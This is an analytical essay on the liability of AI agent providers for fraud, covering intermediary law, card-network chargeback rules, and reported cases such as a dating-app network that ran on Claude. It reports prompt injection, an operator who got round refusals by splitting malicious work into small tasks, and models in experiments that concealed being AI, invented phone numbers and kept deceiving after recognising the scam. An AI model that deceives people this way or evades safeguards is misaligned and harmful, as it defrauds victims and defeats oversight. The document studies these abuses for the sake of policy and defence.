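# What Duties AI Agent Providers Should Bear for Downstream Fraud

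## Who supplies an agent, how fraud reaches it, and what a duty could require

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. The user states a goal and the agent works out the steps, which may include searching the web, writing to strangers, opening accounts and paying for things. Fraudsters can use an agent as a tool, or trick somebody else's agent into handing over money or information. Downstream fraud is either kind of fraud, committed after a company has supplied the agent to a customer.

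People commit fraud through banks, card networks, telephone carriers and websites, and courts and legislatures have given some of these businesses duties and shielded others from liability. Lawyers call them intermediaries, meaning businesses that carry, host or process what other parties do. Companies that supply AI agents are now in a similar position, but there is still little law on what they owe. Their duties should depend on who can see a fraud, who can stop it, and how much stopping it would burden everyone else.

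### From the model to the victim

A model developer trains the underlying AI model. An agent provider supplies customers with an agent, or with hosted access to the model that runs it. The same company often does both. Some customers use the agent themselves. Others, called deployers, are businesses that build an agent into their own product, such as a bookkeeping app, and offer it to users. A reseller between the provider and the customer may sell access to the provider's model, perhaps hiding who the end user is. The fraud victim may never have heard of any of these companies.

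*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this chain in detail. It records the views of a working group of more than twenty people from law firms, universities, government and industry, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The deployer in the table below is close to what IMDA calls a system provider.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
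|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in tests; little of its later use | Some misuse, by training the model to refuse; later use only if the model runs on servers it controls |
| Agent provider | The customer's account and payment details, and the text that passes through its servers; often not the deployer's users | An account; risky actions, through built-in limits and approval steps |
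| Deployer | Its own users and the purpose of its product | One user's access; the tools and permissions the agent has |
| User | The instructions and, if they look, the results | The task, by refusing approval or withdrawing access |
| Victim | A message, a website or a missing payment | Their own payment, if they grow suspicious in time |

According to IMDA, the model developer has the most influence over how an agent behaves in general but knows the least about any particular use. Companies further down the chain know how the agent is used but have less influence over the model. The group disagreed about what this means for developers' responsibility. Some members would limit developers to guarding against general risks, because nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Others thought developers should bear more responsibility because they control the model.

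For fraud, the gap in the middle of the chain matters at least as much. Suppose a user of the bookkeeping app sends people demands for payment of debts that do not exist. The agent provider has the text of the demands on its servers but may know only the name of the app. The app's owner knows the user but may never look at the text. Either company could end the scheme quickly, but each may know only part of what is happening.

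A duty to suspend accounts only works if the provider still runs the service, as a developer does when it serves its model over the internet. Once a developer has released the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, it can't cut off people who run the model themselves.

### Fraud through an agent and fraud on an agent

In fraud through an agent, the provider's customer, or a user of that customer's product, uses the agent to deceive others. The agent might message strangers while posing as a romantic interest to get money from them. A network of dating apps used Anthropic's model Claude for this kind of fraud. In fraud on an agent, an outsider deceives an honest user's agent, for instance by emailing a false invoice that the agent then pays.

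*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) draws a similar distinction. Its "bad tool problem" covers people who use agents to do harm faster and on a larger scale, which includes fraud through an agent. Its "errant tool problem" covers agents that exceed their users' wishes, such as a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. Fraud on an agent resembles the second problem, except that an outsider causes the error and profits from it.

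Fraud can reach an agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that this works because an agent processes all text the same way, whether it comes from its user or a stranger's web page, and has no cryptographic means of verifying who its legitimate user is. A plain lie can also be enough. The paper describes an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent disclosed 124 emails, containing Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical records, after someone other than its owner presented the request as urgent.

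The two kinds of fraud leave their victims in different legal positions. A user whose agent pays a swindler usually has a contract with the provider or the deployer, but the company wrote the terms, which may well make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. A stranger deceived by an agent has no contract with anyone in the chain and must sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. IMDA's group questioned whether a company that builds an agent has a close enough relationship with such strangers to owe them any duty of care. If it did, the duty would need some limit so that it did not extend to everyone.

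The provider also faces a different problem in each kind of fraud. When someone uses an agent to commit fraud, the culprit may be the provider's own customer, who will lie to the provider. When an outsider defrauds the agent, for example by sending it a fake invoice, the customer would gladly help the provider, but knowing who the customer is reveals nothing about the outsider.

### Five duties

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. The check can range from a working phone number to a passport and company papers. It deters people who need to stay anonymous and gives investigators a name to start from. But unless the rule says otherwise, it covers only the provider's direct customer, which may be a deployer with thousands of users or a reseller with reasons not to disclose who its customers are.

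A monitoring duty obliges the provider to look for signs of fraud without waiting for a complaint. The provider might compare new accounts with ones it has already closed, or scan an agent's messages for the patterns of known scams. Of the five duties, only this one can catch a fraud in progress before anyone has reported it. It also requires inspecting honest users' traffic, and the system will wrongly flag some honest users or transactions as fraudulent (false positives).

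Under a duty to act on notice, the provider must investigate or stop a specific fraud once someone reports it. This costs much less than monitoring because the victim, the bank or the police have already found the fraud. But by then the first victims have lost their money, and someone who has spent weeks writing to a fake suitor may not know that an agent wrote the replies, let alone which provider supplied it.

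That is one reason to give providers a duty to keep logs that connect a message or payment to an account, and the account to a person who can answer for it. IMDA lists record-keeping requirements among the ways to help claimants who cannot otherwise get proof. Riedl and Desai make a related point from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. It encourages human agents to disclose whom they act for, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with that person and knows whom to hold responsible if things go wrong.

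A reimbursement duty obliges the provider to repay a victim, whether or not the payer was at fault, but leaves the provider free to choose its precautions. The company that repays need not bear the whole loss. IMDA's group discussed an arrangement in which one company compensates the victim first and then recovers shares of the loss from others in the chain.

### When a company has to pay

These duties set out what a provider must do, while standards of liability determine whether it pays when a loss occurs. Under negligence, a company pays if it owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. A reimbursement duty is in effect strict liability for a defined class of losses. Liability for knowing assistance applies to a company that helped a fraud it knew about. Some related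 rules also cover those who merely had reason to know. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, describes reason to know as the American standard for booksellers and other distributors of defamatory material.

Each standard has a weakness that agents make worse. Under negligence, a claimant may have to prove whether the fault lay in the model's training, a tool, the deployer's design or the user's instructions. Some members of IMDA's group thought this nearly impossible for an outsider, while others expected courts to cope as they have with earlier technologies. Strict liability spares the victim that inquiry. Critics in the group objected that it treats careful and careless companies alike, although a careful company should have fewer losses to pay for. A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge of the fraud is the easiest on honest providers, but it gives every provider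 a reason not to look for fraud.

### Why burden an intermediary at all

The fraudster is the obvious person to pay for a fraud. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, gives two reasons why that often fails on the internet: the wrongdoer is costly to identify, and once identified may have no money. Internet service providers, his subject, are easy to find and sue, but he did not think this was enough to make them liable, since the makers of computers, browsers and modems are easy to find too. He would extend liability only to parties that can prevent the misconduct at reasonably low cost.

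The idea behind that limit comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he took it as given that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits the book with an influential simplification of that goal, which is to place legal responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", or least-cost avoider. If a bank can block a payment for less than a provider would spend on spotting the scam, the responsibility belongs with the bank, however rich the provider is.

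Often nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest placing the cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the party that turns out to be better placed to avoid it. This favors burdening companies in the chain over burdening strangers, because a provider can write security requirements into a deployer's contract or charge more for risky uses, while the victim of a romance scam can't bargain with either company. They also hold that efficiency is only one ground for such choices, and that a society may care who ends up poorer.

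Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, took up the case of people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it but might be able to prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. As Zittrain sets them out, his conditions for making such gatekeepers liable are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. The gatekeeper's private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
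3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could turn.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, including the friction that policing brings into a gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else.

Fraud from abroad under a false name easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is arguable, because a provider has a reputation to protect but earns as much from a fraudster's subscription as from any other. The third is harder to satisfy, because a customer whom one provider turns away can try another or download a model and run it at home. Riedl and Desai point out that running a model without safety training often takes suitable hardware and technical ability, which will stop some people.

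The fourth condition may be the most difficult. Hamdani observed that in cases like these it is usually clear that a user can technically be blocked, but hard to tell legitimate activity from illegitimate. For example, "Can you send it today?" could appear in a scam or in a message between sisters.

### Two precautions and three rules

A small example shows how much the choice of liability rule can matter. A provider can adopt either or both of two precautions, which prevent different losses. Precaution A might be a brief check on new accounts that write to thousands of strangers, and precaution B an automatic freeze on any account whose agent mentions money. The figures could be in millions of dollars.

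| Precaution | Cost to provider | Cost to honest users | Losses prevented | Net gain to society | Net gain to a strictly liable provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 4 | −3 | 3 |

Only A is worth adopting for society, since it costs a total of 3 and prevents losses of 5, while B costs 7 and prevents losses of 4. A provider with no liability adopts neither, because each would add to its costs without saving it anything. A provider that is strictly liable but does not bear its users' costs adopts both, because it spends 3 and avoids paying out 9. The two measures also cost honest users 7, which brings the total cost to 10 for preventing losses of 9. On these figures, strict liability leaves society slightly worse off than no liability.

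Hamdani worked out the same problem for a company that hosts other people's websites. Each photograph on a site is worth 200 to the site's owner, one in ten infringes somebody's copyright, and each infringement does 1,000 in harm. Two filters each cost 20 per photograph. The first catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. The second catches 60 percent but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones. An owner who ran her own server and paid for all the harm would choose the first filter, because she would net 120 per photograph with it and 110 with the second. A hosting company on a flat fee gains nothing from a lawful photograph, so it compares only its own costs, which are the filter and the harm from infringements the filter misses. These come to 70 per photograph with the first filter and 60 with the second, so the company chooses the second even though it removes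 too many lawful photographs.

Smaller penalties do not solve the problem in the agent example. The provider adopts B once it must pay more than 25 percent of the losses, and A once it must pay more than 40 percent, so any penalty large enough to make it adopt A also makes it adopt B. Hamdani likewise thought reduced penalties would work only in a narrow set of cases, where the intermediary itself loses money on each lawful item it blocks, as an auction site does when it earns a share of every sale.

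Competition might do better. If so many frozen customers left for a rival that the provider bore more than half of its users' costs, B would no longer be worthwhile, but A still would. For that to happen, customers would have to be able to tell in advance which provider would freeze them by mistake, and few could.

A negligence standard gives the right result if the court has the right numbers. A provider is negligent if it fails to adopt A, which costs 3 in total and prevents 5 in losses, but not if it fails to adopt B, which costs 7 and prevents 4. A regulator could reach the same result in advance by writing a rule that requires A. Both the court and the regulator would need to know what the precautions cost honest users (1 for A and 6 for B), but those users are scattered and rarely take part in the proceedings. A court that counted only the provider's costs would require B as well, because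 B costs the provider 1 and prevents 4 in losses.

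## A dating-app fraud run on Claude, and what the provider could see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio in China that used the company's model Claude to run a network of fraudulent dating apps. The report refers to the studio as GTG-15001, a label from Anthropic's internal list of groups that abuse AI. The studio was both the deployer and the fraudster. Millions of its messages passed through Anthropic's servers, but according to Anthropic, no single conversation revealed the fraud.

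### How the apps worked

Claude helped the studio build more than 20 apps, including ROMI, KIRA and GRACECHAT, and then wrote the messages for most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly two every second. That is an average of around 500 messages per persona and at most about 95 per user.

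The studio aimed the apps at Americans and advertised that all the profiles belonged to real people. About three in four belonged to AI personas, and users had no way to tell which. Matching and messaging used up a quota, after which users had to buy coins in the app. The personas didn't need to ask for loans or wire transfers, because users were already paying to interact with them.

In its prompt, the studio told Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other parts of the software generated fake likes and profile visits, played recorded clips as "video" if no human was free, and kept track of users who seemed to suspect a bot.

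Claude could not make a live video call or follow a user back on social media, so the studio recruited gig workers by invitation to do this and put their profiles in the same feed. It paid them for each message, call and follow-back. The workers wrote little themselves. A smaller AI model from another company proposed three replies, and the one the worker tapped replaced any reply Claude was about to send. So a user who had matched with a real person may still have been talking to Claude some of the time.

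### What a single conversation showed

Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all of them. The prompt read like the setup for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, where people knowingly chat with a fictional character. According to Anthropic, no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

That is a little generous to Anthropic. The prompt included instructions to hide that the persona was automated and to avoid video calls. A companion app might use similar instructions, because repeated reminders that a character is software would spoil the story, but its users know they are talking to software. Finding the same two instructions behind thousands of dating profiles would have justified checking the app itself, which openly promised real people.

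In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on in character, including with some users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitoring system that searched for such reasoning might have detected the case, although such passages were rare and the search would also have flagged a lot of sad but honest roleplay.

Dividing up the work can hide even a plainly criminal purpose. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

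### Who held the rest of the evidence

Most of the signs that distinguished the dating apps from a companion service lay outside the conversations, and several companies held them.

| Sign of fraud | Who was in a position to see it |
|---|---|
| The same kind of prompt behind thousands of personas | Anthropic, once it had linked the accounts |
| Throwaway accounts that rotated through proxy servers | Anthropic and the resellers |
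| Suggested replies for gig workers; attractiveness scores for faces | The provider of a second AI model |
| Edited profile pictures | The provider of an image model |
| Screens that appeared only during app-store review | Apple and Google, if they saw through the disguise |
| Coin purchases and diverted payments | The app stores and outside payment processors |
| The promise that everyone was human | Anyone who read the advertising |

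The studio designed its apps to mislead the app stores. They contained an interface that was active only during a store's review. The programmers used different names in each app's code so that the stores' similarity checks would not link the apps. A browser inside the apps could send payments to outside processors, and the studio could hide it remotely during a review.

Anthropic learned of the review trick from developer documentation. It does not say how it obtained this documentation, but the studio had used Claude to build the apps, so the text may well have passed through Claude then. In that case, the clearest evidence of bad intent was in the coding sessions, while the conversations with victims looked harmless. A provider that reviews each session separately would have trouble connecting the two.

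Resellers made the connection even harder to make. The studio got access through Chinese resellers and proxy services, which supplied accounts at scale and let it rotate among them and avoid Anthropic's rules on where customers may be. Anthropic explains in its chapter on companies that copy Claude's abilities that such services open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen credentials. They also mix traffic from different customers. In a case about virus research, one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A fraud can be a small part of such an account's traffic, and an identity check would at best identify the reseller.

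The other AI companies had even less evidence of fraud. One received photographs to score and short chats to continue, which an honest dating app might also request. Another received portraits to edit. Neither had reason to suspect fraud unless someone told it what the rest of the system did.

Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, including the throwaway ones and those that employees held directly, and shared its findings with the other AI companies. It gave Apple and Google the identities of the app publishers and details of how they evaded review. It also published the studio's web domains and a server address so that others could look for them. Bans do not always keep an operator out. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a different operation, a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to AI models, the operator returned within days.

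Anthropic does not mention warning any of the 25,000 people. It may have had no way to reach them, since it knew them only through their messages. The app stores were better placed to warn them, at least those who had paid through the stores.

### Frauds that outsiders noticed first

Two other cases came to light because someone outside the AI company noticed the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes one of them, a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that supported several kinds of scam at once. Some members posed as romantic partners and then recommended investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others impersonated gambling sites that offered fake winnings, or police officers who demanded fines.

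These scammers did most of the work themselves and used ChatGPT to write and translate, so this was assisted fraud more than fraud by an autonomous agent. The text also contained much plainer evidence of fraud than the text in the dating-app case. Users generated images of forged passports and legal notices, promised "risk-free" returns and told targets to keep conversations secret. They also used ChatGPT for office work, including keeping records of employees' debts and fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some users were themselves victims of trafficking.

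OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to contact people. Someone who receives a suspicious message on WhatsApp can report it to WhatsApp, but nothing in the message shows that ChatGPT wrote it. OpenAI then banned the accounts and passed further information to other companies and the authorities. It estimated that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets, based on their own communications.

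The other case is older and comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped scammers commit romance fraud. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. Users could ask Claude to write compliments for a potential victim, for example, while other models edited profile pictures. The deployer sold the tool to fraudsters, who carried out the fraud themselves, so identifying Anthropic's customer would not have identified the people who deceived victims. Anthropic found the bot through a lead from an independent researcher.

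Anthropic does not say what led it to the dating apps. But the other two cases suggest that a duty to act on notice, which otherwise depends on victims to report fraud, could be more effective if providers also had to accept reports from messaging services, app stores and researchers.

### Can a filter recognize a romance scam?

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) examined how scammers use AI in romance-baiting and whether existing filters detect it. In this type of fraud, a scammer spends weeks winning a victim's trust and then steers the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and five victims.

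In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on making contact and building trust. Most of this was scripted text conversation, which a model could take over. All 34 insiders who spoke to the researchers from late 2024 on reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly for polishing messages, translating them and drafting replies. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

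The researchers then tested their own agent on 22 volunteers, who each spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was the agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries, with typos and delays added to make it convincing. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 percent of participants (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18 percent (about four). Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

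The comparison favors the agent somewhat. The humans it was compared with had six hours of training and lacked a practiced scammer's experience, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can sustain weeks of friendly conversation than that it would steal more than a professional scammer.

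Gressel and colleagues also gave their agent's prompt to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked each in several ways whether it was an AI. None admitted it. They then generated 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, and ran them through three filters that companies offer to developers. For comparison, they did the same with tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats.

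| Conversations (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% flagged | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The 18.8 percent overstates how well filtering worked, because the researchers found that every flag on a romance-baiting conversation came from a misclassified message. OpenAI's filter, for instance, classified "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Meta's filter did well on the other scams because their messages contain threats or odd requests for money. In romance-baiting, the request for money comes late, and a senior scammer usually makes it. If an agent does only the earlier work, its provider may never see that request.

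These filters judged one message at a time, and OpenAI's and Google's look mainly for abusive language. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence against systems that follow a conversation over several days, as the researchers recommend, or that compare accounts. But it suggests that a monitoring duty would have done nothing about the dating apps if a provider could satisfy it by running a standard content filter.

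### Agents that run the whole conversation

By late 2026, cost was largely no longer an obstacle, at least for short scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play the seller in a common marketplace fraud, in which the seller offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model had 120 conversations with a simulated buyer. The prompt told the models to get $70 for delivering free patio furniture, or half now and half later, and to discourage the buyer from picking it up. Squire did not try to trick the models past their safeguards.

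The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61 percent, usually by the third turn. Running both sides of all the conversations cost about $18 in total, or 2.5 cents per payment. A romance scam takes far more messages, so the cost per victim would be higher, but the dating-app studio evidently thought 2.36 million messages were worth paying for.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, obtained payment in 99 of its 120 conversations, and a version of GPT-6.1 did so in 90. Claude Opus 5.5 obtained payment in only 25, mostly because it dropped the demand for advance payment and let the buyer pay on delivery. Grok 4.7 refused every time. A provider can therefore reduce this kind of fraud through how it trains a model, without inspecting anyone's account. How much that helps depends on whether fraudsters can switch to a more compliant model, and Squire found several cheap ones.

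Squire gave the buyers four personalities. When the seller played along, three of them paid in roughly nine out of ten conversations. The fourth, who wanted proof that the seller was a person who could be found, paid in only 21 percent. Some sellers still got this buyer to pay. Kimi, for example, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer and got paid in all of them.

In 133 conversations the seller recognized a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and took the money anyway. One Claude model reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire treats this as a hallucinated excuse. That seems a bit harsh, though the invented phone numbers are harder to excuse. The prompt never said that the furniture didn't exist, and an honest seller who could deliver might write much the same instructions. As with the dating apps, the text didn't include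 the fact that made the conversation a fraud, and the model couldn't check it.

Muse, a model from Meta, sometimes interrupted its own sales pitch to warn the buyer, also Muse, about scams. The buyer could mistake the warning for a prompt injection. In one such conversation, the buyer ignored the warning, the seller resumed the pitch, and the buyer paid. Training an agent to distrust instructions from strangers can therefore make it distrust their good advice too.

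The 61 percent does not predict how often people would pay, because the buyers were models and their instructions mentioned a simulation. The same model also played both sides, so it is hard to tell a persuasive seller from a gullible buyer. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 senior volunteers and deceived 11 percent of them. But people also fall for emails written by humans, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the AI added.

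### What the providers' cases leave out

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its own "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel. Readers can't tell from such a selection how common fraud through agents is, what share of it the company catches, or how many honest customers lose their accounts in the process, which is the harm that courts and regulators find hardest to measure. A company also has more reason to publish a case that ended in a ban than one it missed for a year. Fraud on models that people download and run themselves won't appear in any provider's records.

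Even the cases that do appear have gaps. Anthropic's figures for the dating apps cover two weeks, and it does not say how long the apps had been running before it acted. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a news report by 凤凰网, noted that Anthropic also left out the victims' ages, their losses, the name of the studio and whether anyone had gone to the police. Without the studio's name, a victim who wanted to sue would have to start from an app's name.

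Other evidence comes from inside the scam industry. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam center in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a single month, using software built on American companies' AI models. That is twice the number Anthropic counted in two weeks for the whole dating-app network. The investigation also drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers (Kinetz, 2026, *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*). These sources aren't a random sample either, but they weren't selected by an AI company.

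The available loss figures are large but mostly irrelevant here, because none separates fraud that used AI from fraud that did not, or shows how much fraud would have failed without AI. A republished version of the Associated Press story *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026) gives a Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* cites an FBI count of nearly $4.9 billion in reported online fraud losses that year among Americans aged 60 and over, from more than 147,000 victims. Romance-scam losses rose by 38 percent in 2025, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*.

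OpenAI's only information about losses to the Cambodian network came from the scammers' own talk of individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, which it could not verify. Anyone setting a reimbursement duty for agent providers would therefore not know, even roughly, how much the providers would have to repay.

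## Card networks: who pays for a fraudulent purchase, and what changes when an agent buys

Card companies have the loss figures that AI companies lack. When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the claim goes through a system that counts it, gives it a reason code and determines which business pays. Most of the rules are private contracts that Visa and Mastercard impose on banks, and that banks impose on shops. AI agents have begun to shop within this system, and some also log in to their users' bank accounts, where the rules are different and much less settled.

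### A $200 jacket

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to buy a $200 jacket online. Besides the thief, the purchase involves the cardholder, the bank that issued the card (the issuer), the card network, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the merchant.

1. The merchant sends the card details to the acquirer, which forwards them through the network to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the account, runs its own fraud model and approves the purchase within a second or two.
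3. The issuer pays the $200 minus a fee, the network and the acquirer take their own fees, and the merchant receives perhaps $195 and ships the jacket.
4. The cardholder notices the charge and reports it. The issuer credits her account and sends the transaction back through the network, which is called a chargeback.
5. The network takes the $200 from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the merchant, usually with a handling fee.
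6. The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

The cardholder pays little or nothing for a fraudulent purchase. Under the Truth in Lending Act, an American whose credit card is lost or stolen owes at most $50 for unauthorized purchases, even if she was careless. Congress set that limit in 1970 and has never raised it. The cardholder owes nothing if the thief had only the card number, and the networks' "zero liability" policies usually cover the $50 in other cases.

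Who bears the rest depends on where the thief shopped. In a shop, the issuer traditionally paid for fraud if the merchant had obtained approval and followed the network's procedures. Online, where nobody can inspect the card, the merchant normally pays, so in this case it loses both the jacket and the money. An online merchant can usually shift the fraud loss to the issuer by having the customer confirm the purchase with her bank, for example in the bank's app. Many merchants skip this step for most sales because some honest customers abandon the purchase there.

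If the merchant has closed down or disappeared, the acquirer must cover the chargeback. This gives acquirers a strong reason to investigate merchants before signing them up and to hold back part of a risky merchant's income as a reserve.

### The 2015 shift to chip cards

Until the mid-2010s, most American cards stored their data on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase and is much harder to copy. But chips were useful only if banks issued the cards and shops bought the terminals, and each side had reason to wait for the other. In October 2015 the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit-card fraud in shops.

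| Genuine card has | Shop's terminal reads | Who pays for a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe or chip | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Acquirer, which passes the loss to the merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer |

No law required anyone to adopt chips. A small bakery that rarely saw a counterfeit card could keep its old terminal and take the risk, while an electronics shop had good reason to upgrade. The card networks gave fuel stations until 2021 because replacing pumps was expensive.

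Visa reported that the value of counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded to chip readers was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That figure overstates the effect on fraud as a whole, since criminals could take their copied cards to shops that still used the stripe. The Federal Reserve's broader estimates show in-person card fraud falling from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total went up. Online sales were growing anyway, so the chip didn't cause all of the increase in remote fraud, but some criminals very likely moved online.

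The market for stolen cards still reflects this. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*, from a company that sells threat intelligence, counted more than 142 million card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025. Only 15 percent could be used for in-person fraud. Of the records stolen from online purchases, 82 percent included the victim's email address or phone number, which helps criminals trick the victim into revealing a one-time password.

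The chip rule was easy to apply because the transaction data show whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it, so nobody had to decide whether the merchant had taken reasonable care. A similar rule for agents would need a precaution that is as easy to verify, such as a signed record of what the user approved. The rule would probably also push some fraud toward agents and merchants that did not use that precaution.

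### How Visa polices merchants through their banks

Visa has no direct contract with most shops, so it measures fraud and puts pressure on their acquirers. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) gives the formula used in its Acquirer Monitoring Program:

Ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

The program counts the number of online and other remote purchases over a month, not their dollar value, so a disputed $5 song counts as much as a disputed $5,000 watch. A stolen-card purchase can count twice, once when the issuer reports the fraud and again when it files the chargeback.

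Since April 1, 2026, Visa has classed a US merchant as "excessive" if its fraud reports and disputes in a month total at least 1,500 and equal at least 1.5 percent of its online sales. Suppose a shop makes 100,000 online sales in a month, and issuers report 900 of them as fraudulent and dispute 800. If 700 sales are in both groups, only 1,000 separate sales are affected, but Visa counts those 700 twice. The total is therefore 1,700, or 1.7 percent of sales, which puts the shop over both limits. It would have been below the earlier threshold of 2.2 percent.

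The payment processor Checkout.com lists the fees, which Visa's fact sheet omits, in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. The fee is $8 for each dispute or fraud report when a merchant is classed as excessive, after a grace period for the first breach in 12 months. Once that period ends, the fees for the shop's month would come to $13,600, or nearly 14 cents per sale, on top of the chargebacks.

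Visa sets much lower limits for the acquirer than for the merchant. It classifies an acquirer as "above standard" when fraud reports and disputes reach 0.5 percent of all the transactions the acquirer handles, and as "excessive" at 0.7 percent. Checkout.com gives the fee for the lower level as $4 per dispute or report. An acquirer that handles a million transactions a month reaches that level at 5,000 reports and disputes, and this one shop would account for a third of them. The acquirer might therefore drop the shop even if the shop paid all of its own fees.

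Visa also looks for enumeration, in which criminals try card numbers one after another to see which work. A merchant breaches Visa's limit when Visa identifies at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20 percent of the merchant's authorization requests. This monitoring can catch fraud before any cardholder complains. But Recorded Future found that card-testing services on the messaging app Telegram validated at least 27 million card records in 2025.

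Mastercard runs its own program for excessive chargebacks. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* says the lower tier starts at 100 chargebacks in a month and a rate of 1.5 percent, and the upper tier at 300 and 3 percent. If all of the example shop's sales had been on Mastercard, its 800 chargebacks would have come to 0.8 percent, too low a rate for either tier. The same conduct can be excessive on one network and acceptable on the other, so the thresholds reflect how each network counts more than they separate honest businesses from dishonest ones.

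All such ratios depend on somebody complaining. Users of the dating apps that ran on Claude believed they were paying to talk to people, and those who never learned otherwise had no reason to dispute a charge. Purchases made through an app store also normally appear under the store's merchant account. Even a high fraud rate at one small app would hardly change the store's overall ratio.

### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

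An acquirer that drops a merchant for certain reasons, including excessive chargebacks, fraud and money laundering, must add the merchant to a Mastercard database called MATCH. Other acquirers have to check the database before they sign a new merchant. They may still accept a listed merchant, but most won't. Each entry includes the names of the business and its owners, and stays for five years.

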